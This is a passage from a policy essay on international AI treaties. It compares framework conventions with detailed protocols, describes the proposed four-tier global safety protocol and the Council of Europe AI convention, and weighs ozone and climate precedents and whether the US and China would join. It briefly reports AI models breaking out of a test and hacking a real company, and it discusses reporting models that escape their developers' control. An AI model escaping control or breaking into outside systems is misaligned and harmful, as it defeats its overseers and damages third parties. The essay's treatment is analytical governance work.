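They acknowledge the drawbacks. Some governments will do only the minimum that a vague duty requires. Others may join the convention and then reject every protocol, while the public assumes that the problem is under control. They also cite the legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück, who warns that governments settle for a framework when they are deadlocked, so the protocols will be hard to negotiate too.

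Villalobos and Maas therefore recommend a hybrid, in which governments write firm duties on subjects where they already agree and leave the rest for protocols. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste did this, with detailed rules on transport and a later protocol on liability. An AI convention could prohibit certain dangerous systems and let an international body check compliance from the start. It could also list the protocols governments must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines, and make access to members' markets depend on meeting safety standards.

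The hybrid works only if governments agree on something definite. Villalobos and Maas cite UN resolutions calling for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI as evidence of such agreement, but those adjectives don't specify what to prohibit. One of their possible red lines is highly advanced AI that can plan far ahead. Companies now sell AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks, so a ban that might have cost them little in 2024 could now cover some of their main products.

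A more detailed plan came from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) lists nine possible protocols on subjects including access to AI, concentration of power, military uses and AI that is too good at persuading people. It proposes starting with a protocol on global safety and security, which would sort AI systems into four tiers.

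| Assessed risk to global safety | What the safety protocol would require |
|---|---|
| Negligible | No common restrictions |
| Manageable | A licence, which each country could issue under common standards |
| Tolerable | Development and use only in a joint international laboratory |
| Unacceptable | No development anywhere until the risk can be reduced |

Five bodies would run this system. A council of governments would set the limits, a scientific commission would assess the risks, and an agency would write standards and monitor compliance. A joint laboratory would develop the riskier AI systems, and an adjudicator would settle disputes.

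This protocol meets all five of the points used earlier to measure thickness except a deadline. It also has far more depth than anything governments have signed on AI, because the leading companies might have to hand over their most advanced work to an international laboratory.

Much would depend on the risk estimates. Cass-Beggs and colleagues want regulators to consider a reasonable range of estimates when scientists are unsure, and to act on the most cautious. Suppose the council allows licences only for models with less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year. Regulators would then refuse a licence for a new model if estimates ran from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000. But Schneier and Krueger both signed the 2023 extinction statement while disagreeing enormously about the danger. If the commission counted Krueger's pessimism as reasonable, it might have to prohibit every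 frontier model. Countries would end up arguing over whose estimates to include because the statement had left that disagreement unresolved.

Some later proposals focus on creating an institution. One is for an international AI organisation modelled on Intelsat, a satellite network that governments owned jointly. The September 2026 call for control of frontier AI also raised the idea of a new institution, but its signatories did not say what kind of treaty would create it.

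### The convention that already exists

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, separate from the European Union. In September 2024 it opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature (Council of Europe, 2024). Governments that join must take measures to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

Some of the duties are fairly definite. If an AI system could significantly affect people's rights, they must be able to get enough information to contest its decisions and to complain to an authority. Governments must have procedures for assessing AI's risks, and must report on their progress within two years of joining. Other duties are easy to meet. For example, each government must assess whether it needs to ban certain uses of AI, but it complies even if it decides that no ban is needed.

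The exemptions matter more for catastrophic risks. The treaty does not cover national defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, although they are expected to respect international law. It also leaves out research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with people's rights. A company that trained a dangerous model and never released it might therefore fall outside the treaty.

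Governments must apply the treaty to their own agencies and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, they can either apply the treaty's principles and duties or take "other appropriate measures" to address the risks. Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second. The EU said it would apply the principles and duties through its existing AI Act.

This choice was a compromise. According to *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell 2025), a study for the Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin, the European Commission wanted the treaty to cover companies unless a government opted out. American negotiators said they could sign only if governments had to opt in, and Canada, Japan and Britain backed them. The Americans did want the treaty to cover national security, partly so that governments such as China's could not join without accepting limits on their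 security services, but the Commission had no mandate from EU members to agree. Far fewer business representatives attended the meetings once the July 2023 draft was out, apparently because they saw little to worry about.

Hoxtell concludes that the two exemptions will probably limit the treaty's effectiveness, though its general, technology-neutral wording should help it stay relevant. The Council of Europe's own parliamentary assembly, PACE, regretted that the treaty did not cover companies and public bodies equally. The treaty requires little new of EU countries, because complying with the AI Act already satisfies it.

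The Europeans gave up broader coverage of companies to attract more countries, above all the United States. The Biden administration signed the convention, but Hoxtell considers the United States highly unlikely to ratify it under Trump. So far the concession has brought signatures from several important countries, but no ratifications outside the EU.

The Council of Europe's AI treaty had not entered into force by late October 2026. Twenty countries and the EU had signed it, but only the EU had ratified it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The EU ratified it in May 2026 on behalf of its 27 countries, but that counts as one ratification, and the EU is not a member of the Council.

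This delay is not unusual. Diplomats wrote the Montreal Protocol before the Vienna Convention was in force, but they had left Vienna with instructions to do so. The Council of Europe does not seem to have planned a protocol on AI safety. The preamble to its treaty allows for further instruments, which the conference of the parties could propose, but the conference will not exist until the treaty is in force. In the meantime, a new committee looks after the treaty (Council of Europe, *New Committee Established*). The closest thing to a protocol is a plan by the Council of Europe's education experts to propose a legal instrument on AI in schools.

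### Is AI more like ozone or climate change?

Supporters of a framework convention want to repeat the success of the ozone treaties, so it matters how closely AI risk resembles ozone depletion.

| | Ozone | Climate | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What governments can limit | Tonnes of certain chemicals | Tonnes of certain gases | Computing power, as a rough guide to danger |
| Who produces it | A few chemical companies | Almost everyone | A few developers, though others can copy released models |
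| Substitutes | Available soon after the protocol | Available for many uses, after decades of work | Safer or narrower systems for some uses |
| How to check | Production and trade records | Mostly fuel and energy records | Chips, data centres and tests of models |

Computing power is AI's closest equivalent to a tonne of CFCs, because developers can count the calculations they use to train a model. But developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power, while a tonne of CFCs always does the same damage. If the computing power needed to train an equally capable model halved each year, then after three years a fixed limit would allow a model that would once have needed eight times as much. Governments could keep lowering the limit, but they would need a procedure as quick as the Montreal Protocol's. Cass-Beggs and colleagues also propose testing models directly for dangerous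 abilities, although they describe the methods as still in their infancy.

AI looks more like ozone in having few producers. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build the most capable models, and they depend on advanced chips that only a few firms can make. But once a developer publishes a model, anyone with suitable computers can copy and run it. A treaty therefore has to stop a dangerous model before its release, whereas the ozone treaty could phase down production gradually.

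The comparison with the ozone treaties is weakest on substitutes. A refrigerator with a different coolant keeps food just as cold, but if a model is dangerous because it can find weaknesses in any computer system, any substitute that is equally good at finding them will be dangerous too. A hospital that only wants to read X-rays can use a narrower system, but a company that wants an AI able to do any office job can't. Developers need a way to make general systems safe, and Cass-Beggs and colleagues said in 2024 that nobody had a reliable one. A treaty might help produce one, as the Montreal Protocol encouraged companies to look for new chemicals. If developers could not sell a model until they had shown it to be safe, they would have more reason to pay for safety research.

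Inspectors could count chips and look for large data centres more easily than they could examine a model, but Cass-Beggs and colleagues thought in 2024 that many tools for monitoring computing power needed much more research. Governments would also find AI inspections more intrusive than inspections of CFC factories, because an inspector with access to a leading AI model could learn far more of military value.

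A ban on selling chips to non-members, modeled on Montreal's trade ban, would have little force without the United States, which controls much of the supply chain. The United States was also the most powerful country in the Montreal negotiations, but there it was pushing for controls.

### Is there time for two steps?

Governments took less than four years to get from the ozone framework convention to a protocol in force, and between eight and 16 years for air pollution, climate and tobacco. Villalobos and Maas add two biodiversity protocols, which entered into force 10 and 21 years after their framework convention did.

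AI has changed a great deal in less than the shortest of these periods. In March 2023 OpenAI's newest model was GPT-4, which people mostly used by typing questions into a chat window. In July 2026, three years and four months later, AI models broke out of a test and hacked a real company. If governments had adopted a framework when GPT-4 came out and worked as fast as the ozone negotiators, their first protocol would have entered into force around the end of 2026, after the hack. The Council of Europe was slower. Its ministers made AI a priority in July 2019, and seven years later their treaty was still waiting for ratifications. Its parliamentary assembly (PACE) acknowledged in *Protecting democracy from disruptions caused by artificial intelligence* (2026) that efforts to govern AI were not keeping up with innovation.

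This is a strong argument against waiting years between the two steps, but a single detailed treaty might take just as long to negotiate. Governments could adopt a framework and its first protocol together, and agree to apply them provisionally while they wait for ratifications. A treaty can also enter into force within a year when governments want it to, as the Paris climate agreement did, though it helped that they could choose their own targets.

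### Would the United States or China join?

*The Early Death of International AI Governance*, by the AI policy writer Anton Leicht, argues that better treaty design will not solve the main problem, which is that no major AI power has a good reason to join a preventive treaty. If the US government wanted to change how American companies develop AI, it could do so with its own laws. Anyone who follows a process led by China risks losing access to American chips and models. Other countries lack the leverage to push the US and China into an agreement, and their proposals can look like attempts to catch up.

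Checking compliance would make joining even less attractive, because outsiders might need access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) or to other details that governments increasingly treat as strategic secrets. Leicht accepts that researchers have made verification more feasible but doubts that suspicious governments would trust it.

He also expects governments to keep changing their minds about what AI is for. Officials might begin by negotiating over deepfakes and jobs, only for their leaders to decide halfway through that AI is a matter of national security and discard the earlier compromises. He gives the EU's AI Act as an example, since it nearly failed after AI became a prominent political issue. (It did pass, however.)

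Events since then mostly support Leicht. At the UN in September 2026, Trump rejected any "globalist scheme", so even a very vague convention seems unlikely to win his support.

Leicht's argument about American interests is weaker. US law can restrain American companies, but it can't stop a Chinese developer from building a dangerous model. The closer Chinese developers come to the frontier, the more the United States stands to gain from an agreement that covers both countries. China has the same reason to want limits on American companies. Whether either government acts on this depends on how dangerous it thinks the models are and whether it expects to win the race.

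Leicht expects governments to make narrow agreements in response to crises instead. His model is the 2015 deal on Iran's nuclear programme, which dealt with one danger from one country and won support from the United States, China and Russia. He wants experts to prepare short, modular proposals that leaders could adopt at a crisis meeting. The understandings between Trump and Xi on military AI fit this pattern fairly well, but the incidents of 2026 have not yet led to even a narrow treaty. Such agreements can also be fragile, as the United States showed when it left the Iran deal in 2018.

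### Starting with fewer countries or fewer subjects

A group of willing countries could adopt strict rules and let others join later. Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggest this for their safety protocol, although they think the protocol must eventually apply everywhere. The group's power would come mainly from its market.

Suppose an American developer earns $40 billion a year, a quarter of it in the group's countries. If passing the group's safety tests costs $2 billion a year, the developer will pay for them, because leaving would cost it $10 billion in sales. But if the group demands that the developer stop training more powerful models anywhere, and stopping would cost $15 billion, the developer would do better to leave. A small group can therefore probably get developers to test their models, but getting them to halt development is much harder. The group also has little control over models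 that a company uses only inside its American offices.

The Council of Europe's experience is discouraging. Hoxtell points out that even fairly like-minded governments had trouble agreeing on binding rules. Outsiders may also resent rules they had no part in writing. India has stayed out of the Council's 2001 convention on cybercrime, partly because it was not involved in the negotiations. One of Hoxtell's interviewees warned that strong regional treaties can also prompt opponents to start weaker ones at the UN.

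Governments could instead invite every country to join a treaty on a single subject, such as testing. The treaty could set common tests and let each country run them on its own developers' models, so no foreign inspector would need to see the models' weights. This would partly answer Leicht's objection about secrecy, but each government would have to trust the others' testers.

A duty to report incidents would reveal less. The 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents is an encouraging precedent. After the explosion at Chernobyl that April, the Soviet Union failed to warn its neighbours, and Swedish monitors raised the alarm. Governments adopted the convention five months later, and it entered into force the following month. The drafters could work from voluntary guidelines that the International Atomic Energy Agency had published in 1985. They made the convention easier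 to join by leaving the reporting of nuclear weapons accidents voluntary.

An AI version could require governments to warn each other when a model breaks into outside systems or escapes its developer's control. It would have little depth because it would not limit what anyone builds, but the duty would be specific enough that a government could clearly violate it. This duty would be harder to enforce than a duty to report nuclear accidents. Radiation crosses borders and sets off other countries' detectors, whereas an AI model that escapes control inside a company's own network may leave no sign outside it. Governments would first need laws that make companies report such incidents to them.

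Villalobos and Maas note that most protocols are open only to countries that have joined the framework convention. If negotiators put incident reporting in a protocol, the United States would have to accept a general scheme for governing AI before it could take part. A separate treaty would avoid this. Its members could still meet every year and add subjects, but the more openly they planned to do so, the more the treaty would resemble the kind of scheme Trump has rejected.
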